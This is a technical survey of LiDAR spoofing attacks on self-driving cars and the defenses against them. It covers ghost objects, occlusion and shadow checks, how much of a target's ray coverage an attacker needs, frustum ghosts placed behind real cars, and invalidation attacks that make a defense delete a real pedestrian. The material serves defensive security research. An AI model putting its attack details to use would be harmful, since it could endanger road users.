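Even the best case in the table has one false decision every 1.8 hours. If a car met one attack in 10,000 hours of driving, that rate would mean about 5,600 false alarms for each real attack.

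### What waiting costs

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of a car traveling at 50 km/h, and the car can brake at 8 m/s². If it brakes at once, it stops in about 12 m. If the software waits two more sweeps to confirm the pedestrian is real, the car travels 2.8 m before braking and only just stops in time. After a wait of four sweeps, it hits the pedestrian at 23 km/h, and after ten sweeps, at almost 48 km/h. These figures leave out all other delays in the software and the brakes.

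The software can instead treat each new object as real and drop it only after several flags. The car may then brake for a ghost until the software drops it. Four sweeps of full braking would slow the car from 50 to about 38 km/h, which is unpleasant and may surprise the driver behind, but the car wouldn't stop in the road.

### Responses to a flagged object

CARLO and the local objectness predictor delete the bounding box of every object they flag, including any real object flagged by mistake.

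As a rough calculation, suppose hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking for a ghost. The vehicle should then delete an object only if it is at least 1,000 times as likely to be a ghost as to be real. A flag from Shadow-Catcher multiplies the odds that the object is a ghost by 0.94 / 0.069, or about 14, so the object would have to be about 70 times as likely to be a ghost as to be real before the check ran. On an ordinary street, the object is far more likely to be real, so one flag from one check is not nearly enough to justify deleting a nearby pedestrian.

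Deleting an object's box may not keep the car from reacting to the object. According to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the planning software receives the raw obstacle points as well as the detected objects. By default, a separate program also groups these points into clusters, from which the tracker can start new tracks. The car might therefore still stop for a pedestrian whose box a check has deleted. It might also still stop for a ghost, unless the defense removes the ghost's points too, as MirrorGuard does.

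Lowering an object's confidence score is a milder response than deleting it. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, describes a simple tracker that adds each detection's confidence score to the track's score, up to a maximum of 3, and subtracts 0.3 for each sweep without a match. If a check deletes a pedestrian detected with a score of 0.8, the track loses 0.3. If the check halves the score instead, the track still gains 0.4 and builds up at half the normal speed, but so would the track of a persistent ghost.

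The car can also slow down gently while it gathers more evidence. Braking at 2 m/s² during a wait of four sweeps shortens the later emergency stop by about 2 m, assuming the car can then brake at 6 m/s². This offsets about a third of the 5.6 m that the wait adds to the stopping distance, and passengers would hardly notice the braking if the flag turned out to be right.

Another sensor can sometimes settle whether an object is real. The 2019 paper *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* suggests comparing the lidar with cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors, but notes that this requires most of the sensors to be working correctly. At night or in fog, a camera's failure to detect a pedestrian is weak evidence that nobody is there.

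A vehicle can also check its lidar scan against those of its neighbors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) do this in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, assuming that an attacker can usually spoof only one vehicle at a time. Their method estimates where the real obstacles are, and a control algorithm keeps the vehicle away from those locations. The method needs a neighbor that can see the same area and a trustworthy link to that neighbor.

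The lidar's raw light signal could supply more evidence, since it contains details that the finished point cloud leaves out. A defense by Suzuki and colleagues looks for spoofing in this signal. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes the defense as effective but notes that commercial lidars typically don't give access to the raw signal.

The remaining option is to log the flag and let the vehicle drive as normal. This gives no protection during an attack, but it is a sensible first stage for any new check. Many hours of logged driving would show how often the check is wrong and how long its mistakes last, without putting anyone at risk.

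### Does the tracker make deletion safe?

*Exorcising ''Wraith''*, which introduced the local objectness predictor, defends deleting suspected ghosts on the grounds that a tracker usually starts a track after detecting an object in 6 frames in a row and drops it only after 60 frames without a match. A successful attack can therefore add a ghost to the car's record of its surroundings much more easily than an occasional false deletion can remove a real object.

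These numbers come from a camera system running at 30 frames a second, so they correspond to 0.2 seconds and 2 seconds. Two trackers used with lidar drop objects sooner. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* gives a track a default lifetime of 1.0 second, or ten sweeps. An earlier version of Autoware's tracker treated a track as reliable after three measurements, for both pedestrians and cars. Waymo's simple tracker keeps an object through at most ten misses in a row, and fewer if the object is new. For example, a pedestrian detected twice with a score of 0.6 has a track score of 1.2, which four misses use up.

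How well the argument works for a pedestrian close ahead depends on whether the tracker already has a track. Suppose it does, the car is traveling at 50 km/h, and Shadow-Catcher starts to flag the pedestrian at 10 m, the limit of its intended range. The car covers those 10 m in 0.7 seconds, so a track that lasts one second outlasts the approach, and the argument holds.

At 10 km/h the same 10 m takes 3.6 seconds. If a wall behind the pedestrian causes a false flag in every sweep, the track ends after one second, with 7 m still to go.

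The argument is weakest for a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van, because there is no track to preserve. The tracker in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019) creates a track only after matching a new detection in a set number of consecutive frames. A deletion interrupts the sequence, and if false deletions persist, the track never starts. If the tracker needs six detections in a row and each has an independent 6.9% chance of being wrongly deleted, the track takes 7.8 sweeps to start on average. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels about 2.4 m during the extra 1.8 sweeps.

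Tracking can also make a ghost last longer. Zhang and colleagues' survey of sensor attacks treats tracking as a step that can turn an error in some frames into a continuous one. In the Apollo simulation described in *Exorcising ''Wraith''*, the ghost still appeared on the display after tracking when the predictor was switched off. If a check misses a ghost for three sweeps and then deletes it from every later sweep, a tracker like Autoware's could keep it for another second.

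The argument therefore supports deleting distant objects, and nearby ones with an established track if the flags are brief, but not deleting a new object close ahead.

### Braking when the check cannot tell

Sun and colleagues would rather have a vehicle brake for a spoofed car that its software can't tell from a real one. Their view concerns objects that pass the checks, so it is compatible with deleting objects that fail. The two approaches conflict when an object fails narrowly, or fails one check and passes another. For a pedestrian-sized object directly ahead, braking is the better choice, because ignoring a real pedestrian would be worse than braking for a fake one.

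But braking can also be dangerous, especially at high speed. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) simulates highway driving with false and misplaced objects in the lidar data. Even false objects that appeared briefly could trigger unsafe braking, delay the response to real hazards and make the car's control unstable. How consistently a false object persisted mattered more than errors in its position.

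Braking when in doubt also gives some attackers what they want, since a spoofed object can hold a car at a green light for as long as the attack continues. That blocks traffic but is unlikely to injure anyone. It seems reasonable for a car to stop for doubtful objects at low speed, and to slow gradually at first on a highway if it would still have enough room to stop later.

### Wet roads and bad weather

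Rain changes the evidence the checks rely on. Capraru and colleagues report that in heavy rain the number of ground points beyond 12 m falls by more than 90%. They also cite field measurements in which a film of water 0.53 mm deep halved the maximum range of a Velodyne VLP-16.

CARLO's fast test can miss ghosts on a wet road because rays that pass through a ghost may return nothing from the road, leaving no points behind the ghost to reveal it. For ghosts at least 10 m away, Capraru and colleagues found that at most about 10% of the points were behind the ghost. With 20 or fewer false points, that share was usually 0 and very rarely about 5%. They set the upper limit for genuine objects at about 90%, so these ghosts easily pass the test. A limit that high would also let many ghosts pass on a dry road.

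Shadow-Catcher also accepted ghosts as genuine in the same researchers' rain tests. The method that searches for hidden objects by their shadows labeled ghost clusters as hidden objects. Both the penetration and shadow checks failed at about 10 m and beyond, mainly because the road was wet, however hard it rained. A ghost at 5 to 8 m may still be detectable.

The case against the temporal checks is weaker. Capraru and colleagues argue that changing point counts force a developer to choose between missed ghosts and false alarms, citing rain that intensified from 2 to 12 mm per hour in less than 30 seconds. But 30 seconds is 300 sweeps, and ADoPT compares only the last ten. Their example of a count that varies between 50 and 100 points compares different rain rates, so it is little evidence of how counts vary between successive sweeps in steady rain. They give no detection rates for 3D-TC2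 or ADoPT in rain.

They also argue that rain lets an attacker succeed with fewer points. In their simulation, which used PointPillars and two lidar models, 20 points were enough to produce a ghost at every tested distance from 10 to 24 m in clear weather. Rain lowered that number only beyond 20 m. The success criterion was loose, requiring an overlap and a confidence score of just over 10%. The simulator doesn't model wet roads, so they couldn't use it to test the defenses. The evidence that wet roads weaken the checks comes from their earlier experiments, some of which were in a paper still under review at the time.

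One recommendation is to use thresholds that adapt to the weather. A program could, for instance, compare the number of road points around an object with the number that a dry road returns. If most of the points are missing, the penetration and shadow checks should return no result, because an empty region is no longer evidence that an object is real.

Capraru and colleagues give no measurements for other weather, but they expect fog to weaken the signal more than rain does at the same visibility, and dust to make the ground points noisy and patchy, which would cause false alarms in shadow checks. Snow adds scattered points, and a single snowflake low behind a real car could give an otherwise empty shadow a Shadow-Catcher score close to 1.

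### Ordinary scenes that break the rules

Some real objects fail the checks even in dry weather. Few tests have isolated their effects, which are mostly inferred from how each check works.

- **Glass:** Rays pass through a bus with large windows and hit the buildings beyond, which raises its penetration ratio. The same rays also mark much of the inside of the bus as free space.
- **Dark surfaces:** A black car may return so few points that a density check flags it. CARLO is less likely to do so, because a ray that the paint absorbs leaves no point behind the car.
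- **Hanging branches:** Shadow-Catcher ignores most branches behind a car, but not one that reaches the road. A branch in front of the car hides part of it and lowers its point count.
- **Dense crowds:** One person's legs appear in the next person's shadow, people hide parts of each other, and new people keep coming into view. All of the checks can therefore be wrong at once, so requiring two of them to agree helps less.

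Crowds also increase the number of errors. With 30 pedestrians in view, a false-positive rate of 6.9% per object produces about 21 false flags a second, and these are the objects that are most dangerous for the car to delete.

### Do driving systems use such checks?

Autoware contains two programs of this kind, but both are off by default. Autoware's *Perception launch files* describes a setting that turns on one or the other but that has no effect if the developer chooses a particular alternative system for segmenting the point cloud. The default setup uses only lidar to recognize objects, so a developer who wants to confirm a flag with a camera or radar has to add that sensor to the pipeline.

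The default settings in Autoware's validation package are lenient. The map-based program requires about 60% of an object's area to be something other than free space. The other program, the *obstacle pointcloud based validator*, deletes objects that contain too few obstacle points. The required number can vary with distance, starting from 800 points at 1 m, but its default lower and upper limits are both 10. If the program applies these limits as their names suggest, it requires 10 points at every distance, and a 60-point ghost passes. Without the upper limit, a requirement inversely proportional to distance would be about 133 points at 6 m, and a 200-point ghost would still pass.

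A user reported to Autoware that even this lenient point-count program was removing traffic cones that the detector had correctly found. Raising the minimum number of points enough to stop spoofed cars would make such mistakes more common, unless the developer set separate limits for each type of object, which the program allows.

Public sources don't make clear whether commercial robotaxis run similar checks. Their operators may well filter out impossible detections, since ordinary false positives are already a reason to do so. A developer with such a fleet could measure false alarms over thousands of hours of driving, which would provide evidence that the published tests of CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and the other defenses cannot.

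## What an attacker needs to fake occlusion, shadow and motion

CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and the density checks measure different features of a sweep, but their results all depend on ray coverage, the share of the rays aimed at an object's outline that return a point from it. A ghost that covers only a few percent of these rays should fail all three checks, but one that covers them all blocks the view behind it, leaves a clean shadow and has as many points as a real car. The attacker that Sun and colleagues defined in 2020 could cover only a few percent of the rays aimed at a nearby car in KITTI scans. Later spoofing lasers have covered nearly every ray on one widely used lidar.

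### Why the single-sweep checks fail together

In strongest mode, each ray yields one point, so Hau and colleagues treat spoofing as moving a real point to a new place. The false point appears, and the real point behind it on the same ray disappears. Suppose N rays point at the outline of a supposed car, and the attacker puts evenly spread false points on k of them. The ray coverage is c = k / N, and

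rays that still pass through the ghost = N × (1 − c)

ground points left in its shadow ≈ S × (1 − c)

points on the ghost = N × c

where S is the number of ground points in the shadow region before the attack. Every false point therefore makes the ghost denser and also removes some of the evidence against it.

Even a real car lets some rays through. If its penetration ratio is g₀, a ghost with the same outline has

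g = 1 − c × (1 − g₀)

The table uses g₀ = 0.08, the value for the hypothetical example of a real car with an accurate box, and excludes road points inside the box. The last column covers CARLO's slow test.

| Ray coverage | Penetration ratio | Shadow points left | Density compared with a real car | Chance that a cube at the front stays occluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.94 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
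| 50% | 0.54 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.17 | 10% | 90% | 0.02% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 1% | 99% | 45% |
| 100% | 0.08 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

CARLO's slow test is much harder to pass with incomplete coverage. On the KITTI sensor, about 80 rays point at each 25 cm cube at the front of a box 6 m away, and CARLO marks the cube as free if even one ray gets through. If the gaps in the ghost are scattered at random, the chance that all 80 rays stop is c⁸⁰, where c is the chance that any one ray stops. A real car's gaps are mostly at its windows, so CARLO marks fewer of its cubes as free.

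CARLO may never use this advantage, because it runs the slow test only when the fast one is inconclusive. A ghost with 90% coverage has a penetration ratio of 0.17, the same as in the hypothetical example of a real car with a misplaced box. Depending on the thresholds, CARLO could accept the ghost on the fast test alone. Running the slow test on every object directly ahead would prevent this but make CARLO slower.

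Shadow-Catcher's score also changes less smoothly with coverage than the formula suggests. Because the score doesn't depend on the number of points in the shadow, it drops reliably only when almost no points remain or when the remaining points lie near the edges. It is unknown how the program's second classifier would classify a nearly empty ghost shadow.

### Where the approximation fails

The formulas refer to the object's outline, but the checks use the detector's box. A badly placed box raises the penetration ratio of both a real car and a fully covered ghost. This matters mainly because it can force the developer to set a higher threshold. If the developer has to accept ratios up to 0.30 to avoid rejecting real cars with badly placed boxes, the attacker needs a coverage of only 76%.

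Errors in the position of the false points matter less. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) measured how precisely a spoofing laser could reproduce a chosen shape on a Velodyne VLP-16. Individual points were off by about 10 cm within a sweep, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 cm from one sweep to another. A false point can move only along its ray, so these errors make the ghost's surface rough but don't change which rays it blocks. In a box 4 m long, the roughness would free some cubes in the front layer, one of 16, so the slow test would gain little. A check that measured roughness directly might do better, since a car's bodywork is smooth.

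The approximation also fails when rays had no return before the attack. If that applies to a share q of the rays, the ghost's penetration ratio, again leaving out the small share that even a real car lets through, is

g = (1 − c)(1 − q) / ((1 − c)(1 − q) + c)

A ghost that covers 10% of the rays has a ratio of 0.90 on a dry road with q = 0, and 0.47 on a wet road where nine tenths of the rays return nothing. It still has only a tenth of a real car's points, so a density check is more likely than the ratio to catch it on the wet road, provided that the rain hasn't also reduced the number of points from real cars.

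### How far away a fixed number of points is enough

At 6 m, 200 false points cover about 6% of the 3,270 rays that strike the rear of the example car. At 20 to 25 m, they match the average count for a real car in KITTI. Setting the expected number of points equal to the attacker's budget B gives the distance beyond which the attacker can cover every ray:

r = √( w × h / (B × Δθ × Δφ) )

Here w and h are the object's width and height, and Δθ and Δφ are the angular steps between rays. The table applies the formula to the KITTI sensor, assuming a car's rear is 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high and a pedestrian is 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall.

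| False points per sweep | Car's rear | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25 m | 14 m |
| 1,000 | 11 m | 6 m |
| 4,200 | 5.4 m | 3.0 m |
| 6,500 | 4.3 m | 2.4 m |

Hau and colleagues define Shadow-Catcher's effective distance as the range within which an attacker who can spoof 200 points can't produce a convincing shadow. In a 2 m square of empty road, they counted 859 ground points at 5–10 m from the lidar, 288 at 10–15 m and 196 at 15–20 m. A real pedestrian returns about 200 points at 10–15 m. They set the effective distance at 10 m, which they call conservative.

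A 10 m limit is sensible for pedestrians but cautious for cars, because a 200-point ghost 12 m away would still leave most of the rays open. The limit on the attacker's angle also matters mainly at close range, because a laser that can place points across 10° spans the full width of a car only beyond about 10 m.

The effective distance holds only if the attacker can spoof no more points than assumed. An attacker with 1,000 points could give a ghost pedestrian full coverage at 6 m, which is within the 5 to 8 m range in which Hau and colleagues tested their program. They acknowledge that no defense would be viable if the attacker could match the lidar's point density.

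### What lasers have achieved on stationary lidars

*PLA-LiDAR* (2023) describes a laser device that injected up to 4,200 points, about 20 times as many as in earlier work. The researchers used it to create and hide objects in tests with two commercial lidars and three detectors.

Sato and colleagues then placed 6,131 to 7,950 points on the VLP-16 from distances of 2 to 10 m, indoors and in daylight. The points spanned 82° to 102°, and 87% to 99% of the rays in that range had a point. This percentage matters more for the checks than the number of points because it directly measures ray coverage.

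How much of a car an attacker can fake depends as much on the sensor as on the laser. The VLP-16 has 16 beams about 2° apart, and the reported figures imply a horizontal step of 0.2°. With the sensor 1.73 m above the road, the rear of a car at 6 m would return about 600 points. The 200 points that Sun and colleagues measured on this model would cover a third of the car, and the 2023 laser would cover nearly all of it. In the KITTI scans used to test the defenses, 200 points cover 6% of such a car.

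Sato and colleagues conclude that an attacker can spoof a complete nearby car without exploiting any weakness in the detector, and that this breaks the assumption behind CARLO, sequential view fusion and Shadow-Catcher. They base these conclusions on point counts and the shapes they produced, not on tests of the three defenses. The geometry supports them, because at 98.5% coverage the penetration ratio would be about 0.09, and on a 16-beam sensor about four in five cubes at the front of the box would stay occluded.

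The VLP-16 may be a special case, because it was the only one of the seven lidars tested for injection that allowed precise control of the injected shape.

| Lidar | False points placed | Main limit on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | 6,523 | Position errors of 10 to 35 cm |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | 9,711 | False points come in pairs at the same distance |
| Livox Horizon | 19,182 | Random pulse timing scatters points by 26 m |
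| Robosense Helios 5515 | 3,203 | Random pulse timing scatters points by 1.5 m |
| Intel RealSense L515 | 321 | Random pulse timing scatters points by 7.5 m |
| Hesai XT32 | 113 | The sensor accepts only pulses with the right pattern |
| Ouster OS1-32 | 28 | Unusual wavelength; random timing scatters points by 33 m |

The scatter figures are standard deviations. Sato and colleagues could not buy the private lidars used in Waymo's robotaxis, so outsiders cannot tell from these measurements how well an attack would work on those lidars.

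### What lasers have achieved on moving cars

A roadside attacker has to keep the laser on a small sensor that is driving past. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, *PLA-LiDAR* tested its device with the attacker and the victim moving at similar speeds, which largely avoids the problem. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a system that tracks the lidar automatically and tested it on a private road against a human-driven car traveling at up to 60 km/h with a VLP-32c on its roof.

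They injected a false wall at a fixed place on the road. The first three columns of the table give their averages at 60 km/h. The last two are calculated from those averages, assuming a horizontal step of 0.2° and a wall that filled all 32 rows of the scan. If the wall was lower, it covered a larger share of the rays.

| Distance to the false wall | False points | Horizontal angle | Width of the wall | Ray coverage within it |
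|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 410 | 4.7° | 0.4 m | 55% |
| 10–20 m | 676 | 6.6° | 1.7 m | 64% |
| 20–30 m | 1,016 | 10.4° | 4.6 m | 61% |
| 30–40 m | 897 | 10.2° | 6.2 m | 55% |
| 40–50 m | 623 | 8.1° | 6.4 m | 48% |
| 50–60 m | 248 | 3.1° | 3.0 m | 50% |

Close to the car, the false points formed a strip too narrow for a convincing vehicle. They would cover about 15% of a car-sized box at 6 m, which CARLO's fast test should catch. From about 15 m outward, the wall was nearly as wide as a car or wider, but four or five rays in ten still passed through it. The penetration ratio would then be around 0.45, in the range where CARLO might need its slow test. These are estimates, since the published results don't include a run of CARLO on the scans.

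The pattern fits the judgment of Zhang and colleagues in *SoK* that a ghost at medium range is the more realistic threat. Sato and colleagues give a braking distance of 20 m at 60 km/h, so a car at that speed has to brake hard if it reacts to a wall of 1,000 points at medium range, 20 to 30 m away.

In a separate test, Sato and colleagues attacked a small vehicle controlled by the driving software Autoware.ai. The vehicle approached at 15 km/h, stopped in front of the false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The software found obstacles by grouping nearby points into clusters and did not use a neural network to recognize objects, so a defense that checks only the boxes from a neural detector would have had nothing to check. To prevent the stop, it would also have to check the clusters.

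All of these tests took place on straight, flat roads, with the lidar's height known in advance. The attack would be harder on a bend or a hill because the system aimed only from side to side.

### Ghosts behind a real object

An attacker doesn't need high coverage if something real already blocks the rays. Hallyburton and colleagues studied what they call the frustum attack, which places false points in the same line of sight as a real object. The attack needed only a few tens of points and no knowledge of the victim's software. It worked on three types of lidar detector and on five models that combine lidar with a camera, including some that combine the two only at the tracking stage.

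An attacker could place 40 false points to form the rear of a ghost car 15 m ahead, directly behind a real car at 10 m. If 400 rays aim at the ghost's outline, the 40 spoofed rays end on its near face and the other 360 stop at the real car. No point lies behind the ghost's box, so the penetration ratio is 0. Hardly any ray crosses the box, so the free-space ratio is close to 0. The ground behind the ghost is already in the real car's shadow and returns no points. A density check finds few points, but a genuine car mostly hidden behind another also has few.

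With a coverage of 10%, this ghost would pass all three kinds of check. That conclusion follows from the rules of the checks, and it would still be worth testing the ghost against Shadow-Catcher or the local objectness predictor. The ghost works like the partly hidden cars that Sun and colleagues moved into the open, except that the ghost stays where its sparse points are plausible.

A camera gives little protection against the same arrangement because it measures direction well but distance poorly. Its image shows a car in the direction of the ghost because the real car is there, so the image seems to confirm the false detection.

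To appear behind the real car, each false echo has to replace one of that car's own points, so 40 rays seem to have passed through its bodywork. Genuine rays also pass through cars, but mainly through the windows. Software could therefore flag an object whose points all lie behind solid parts of another object. The *ATLAS* benchmark can't be used to develop this test, because it gives priority to the nearest return and so deletes these fake objects before the detector runs.

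A ghost that stays behind a real car usually does limited harm, since the vehicle already has to keep its distance from that car. The risk is greater if the ghost seems to be moving into the vehicle's path, because the vehicle may brake to avoid a predicted collision.

### Faking a believable history

Coverage alone can't pass temporal checks, which also require the spoofed object to appear in consecutive sweeps, start in a plausible place and move as a real object would.

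The tests at 60 km/h suggest that an attacker could make a fake object persist from sweep to sweep. The car's lidar completed about 24 sweeps as the car traveled from 55 m to 15 m from the false wall. That is more than twice as many as ADoPT stores, so a wall that appeared in all of them would soon have a history of earlier detections. The averages don't show how often the wall was missing from a sweep, which also matters for a tracker.

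*D-SLAMSpoof* showed coordinated movement on a real lidar too, but its aim was to confuse the software that estimates the vehicle's own position. The researchers varied the distance of a false wall from sweep to sweep. In their simulations, the wall moved from 1 m to 50 m in five seconds, or about 1 m per sweep at ten sweeps a second, which is an ordinary speed for a car. They limited the movement between sweeps because localization software discards points that jump too far, much as a motion check would. Their experiments did not include an object detector, 3D-TC2 or ADoPT.

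The same paper describes a defense that compares the vehicle's motion as measured by lidar with its motion as measured by inertial sensors, which a laser can't affect. The defense detected localization errors with over 90% accuracy. It would probably miss a single ghost car, because a few hundred false points on one object may not change the estimate of the vehicle's position.

Imprecise timing may give a ghost away. If the whole shape shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 35 cm in each sweep, the typical change between two sweeps is

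√2 × 35 cm ≈ 50 cm

A ghost that shifts half a metre between sweeps a tenth of a second apart appears to move at 5 m/s, often reversing direction in the next sweep, which a parked car would not do. A check on sudden changes of speed could detect this jitter, but only until attackers improve their timing. A tracker that smooths positions would hide it, and ADoPT would often accept the ghost because at least one of the ten earlier sweeps had placed it close to its current position.

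A program that accepts new objects near hidden areas would also accept a ghost that first appears behind a parked van. The attacker would need to fake few points there, and the ghost would build up a tracking history. If it then moved onto open road, rays the attacker hadn't spoofed would pass through it, and the occlusion checks could catch it. The software should therefore repeat those checks in every sweep, without treating earlier acceptance as evidence that the object is real.

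### Recovering the points that the ghost erased

The coverage argument depends on the sensor recording one echo per ray. In dual-return mode, a sensor such as the VLP-32C can record two if the surfaces are at least a meter apart. A ray aimed at a ghost would then return both the false point and the road behind it. The road points remain no matter how many rays the attacker covers, and both the penetration test and the shadow test can use them. A real car would produce second echoes mainly at its windows and edges.

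Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* that the genuine echo still reaches the sensor during an attack, though it is usually weaker than the false one. The full light signal contains both echoes, but the lidar normally discards the weaker one when it picks out a peak.

They used this to recover objects from jamming, in which a laser floods the sensor with pulses and scatters the points at random. Many lidars also measure several rays at the same moment. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so the same false pulse shows up in all of them, while genuine echoes differ depending on what each ray hit. Subtracting the shared pulses left some false ones in and removed genuine ones. A neural network trained on simulated signals did better. On a production-ready lidar that gave access to the full signal, the network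 restored 92% of the hidden vehicles when the sensor was stationary and 73% when it was moving.

These results concern jamming. An attacker creating a ghost sends far fewer pulses, which should make the genuine echoes easier to find, but Yoshida and colleagues did not test this. Ordinary dual-return mode is also less reliable than the full signal, since two false echoes on a ray could take up both returns. Testing it would still be easy, because many lidars already offer the mode.

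### Denser sensors and unpredictable pulses

Hau and colleagues expect lidars with more beams to extend Shadow-Catcher's range. If the attacker's point budget stays fixed, doubling the number of rays per square degree increases the effective distance by a factor of √2, from 10 m to about 14 m.

The number of false points an attacker can inject may vary with the sensor. When Sato and colleagues moved from the 16-beam VLP-16 to the 32-beam VLP-32c, the number rose from 6,523 to 9,711, while coverage fell only from 98.5% to 82.9%. The VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, and a single false pulse reaches both measurements. The 128-beam Velodyne VLS-128 fires eight at once. Denser sensors that fire several lasers at once make a ghost's shape harder to control, but the attacker doesn't need to send a separate pulse for every ray.

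The evidence for randomized pulse timing is stronger. The attacker can't predict when the lidar will fire, so the false points land at random distances. Sato and colleagues simulated this for five detectors trained on KITTI, using timing they had measured on five lidars. The attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time without randomization, and 16% to 34% of the time on average with it. The benefit varied greatly with the training data, though. A version of PointPillars trained on nuScenes detected the fake object every time, at every level of randomization. That version recognized cars from as few as ten points, and the researchers counted any detection that overlapped the target area as a successful attack.

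Randomization does more to protect the detector than to protect the checks, because a false point at the wrong distance still erases the real point on its ray. Suppose an attacker covers every ray to a ghost 6 m away and the distances scatter by 1.5 m, as on the Helios. About half of the points land in front of a car-sized box and nearly all of the rest land inside it. Hardly any lie behind the box, so CARLO's fast test would accept it. With the Horizon's much wider scatter, most of the surviving points would lie behind the box and reveal the ghost.

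Pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar accepts only echoes with a certain pattern, seems to combine better with the checks. On the XT32, false points got through on only 2.1% of the rays. In simulation, limiting the attacker to 100 random points of a car reduced the success rate by only 3% on average, because the detectors still accepted the sparse points as a car. CARLO or a density check should easily catch a nearby ghost with 2% coverage. Fingerprinting and the checks therefore cover weaknesses in each other, but the combination is untested.

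The fingerprints in current lidars are simple, since manufacturers added them to prevent interference between sensors. By 2025, Sato and colleagues could remove at least 96% of the real points within a 20° range on the XT32 and on another fingerprinting lidar, the Hesai AT128. The method hides objects by scattering their points rather than placing a chosen shape, so it doesn't show that an attacker could inject detailed ghosts into these lidars. A longer code would be harder to imitate but would need more pulses per measurement. Eye-safety rules limit the total power, so each pulse would have to be weaker, which would shorten the lidar's range.

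### A second viewpoint

A second lidar at a different position scans the same place along different rays. To fool both sensors, an attacker would have to achieve full coverage on each and make the two fake objects match. Zhang and colleagues based their cooperative defense on this difficulty.

Each vehicle marks the ground under an obstacle, and the ground the obstacle hides, as occupied. The victim's software compares the points of each object its own lidar reports with a neighboring vehicle's occupied area. If some of the points fall where the neighbor has a clear view of empty ground, the software classifies the object as nonexistent. It widens the occupied area slightly to allow for measurement errors and the gaps between rays. In the CARLA simulator, the software correctly identified every attack the researchers tried.

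This is the only defense here that should also catch a ghost behind a real car, because the space that the car hides from one vehicle may be visible from another. But if the neighbor's view of that space is also blocked, the ghost's points fall inside the neighbor's occupied area and the software classifies the ghost as real. The method assumes that the attacker is limited to one lidar and that both vehicles' positions are accurate. If their sweeps are a tenth of a second apart, a car driving at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m between them, and a real system would have to correct for this movement before comparing points.

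A second lidar on the same vehicle offers limited protection. Sato and colleagues note that manufacturers avoid scanning the same area twice because the sensors would interfere with each other, so an attacker may need to fool only one of them. Where the views overlap, the attacker would need another laser and tracking system, which the researchers consider costly but not technically difficult.

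## Attacks that make a check reject a real object

If a vehicle's defense deletes ghost objects, an attacker can make a real car look fake so that the defense removes it from the scene. Hau and colleagues call this an object invalidation attack, and they tested Shadow-Catcher against it.

A needless stop for a ghost can cause a rear-end collision, as in the MirrorGuard simulations, but a vehicle that misses a real object may drive straight into it. In the simulations in *You Can't See Me*, Apollo drove toward a stationary car or pedestrian at up to 32 km/h while a simulated laser deleted the obstacle's points. The vehicle sped up when it should have braked. It could hit the obstacle even if the attack hid it for only 40% of the drive, because the obstacle reappeared too late. A vehicle with speed v and deceleration a needs a distance of

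v² / (2a)

to stop, which is 6.6 m at 32 km/h and 6 m/s². The survey by Zhang and colleagues associates such collisions with objects that are close and stay hidden almost continuously, so the attacker would have to repeat the trick in sweep after sweep.

Lasers can also hide objects when no check is running. Hau, Co and colleagues (2021) simulated an attacker who moves up to 200 of an object's points to random distances behind it, in *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*. Two detectors then found fewer than 25% of pedestrians and cyclists, but the attack had much less effect on objects close to the vehicle. A check makes the vehicle less safe if it lets an attacker use fewer than 200 points to remove a nearby object.

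### One false point in a real shadow

Every ray that would land in a real object's shadow hits the object first. An attacker can put a false point in the shadow by sending a brighter, later echo on one of those rays, which the sensor records in place of the real echo. Suppose a car extends from 6 m to 10 m ahead of a sensor 1.73 m above the road. A ray that hits the car's rear 0.69 m above the road would, without the car, reach the road 10 m away. A delayed echo on a slightly higher ray therefore puts a false point at the near edge of the shadow, where Shadow-Catcher gives points the most weight.

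One such point on the center line of an otherwise empty shadow raises the anomaly score well above the threshold of 0.2. Stray points dilute the effect. If k false points score 1 and m stray points at the edges score 0, the result is

k / (k + m)

One false point is enough if there are up to four stray ones, and ten are enough if there are 40.

### The second classifier

A high score therefore can't be enough to reject an object, which is why Shadow-Catcher has a second classifier. It uses the density of the points. Road points fill a ghost's shadow, whereas an attacker who wants to discredit a real object adds only a few. The classifier works in three steps:

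1. Group the points in the shadow with DBSCAN, using the limits given earlier (six points within 20 cm).
2. Compute the number of clusters and the average number of points per cluster.
3. Use a support vector machine, a standard method for learning a boundary between two classes, to decide whether this pair of numbers belongs to a ghost. The boundary here is a quadratic curve.

If the answer is "ghost", the program rejects the object. Otherwise, it keeps the object and reports an invalidation attack.

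Clusters were absent from 86.2% of genuine shadows but only 4.4% of ghost shadows. The support vector machine classified about 96% of the test shadows correctly, whereas always answering "genuine" would have been right about 80% of the time. Its training data included untouched genuine shadows but none that an attacker had filled with points.

Hau and colleagues therefore worked out separately what an attacker would need. If a shadow already has n₀ points and the attacker adds n, the total must match the clusters that the attacker wants the program to find:

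n₀ + n = number of clusters × average points per cluster,  with n ≤ B

where B is the attacker's point budget. The best attack uses the smallest n for which some number of clusters makes the classifier answer "ghost". Starting from an empty shadow, for example, 200 points could form 10 clusters of 20 or 20 clusters of 10.

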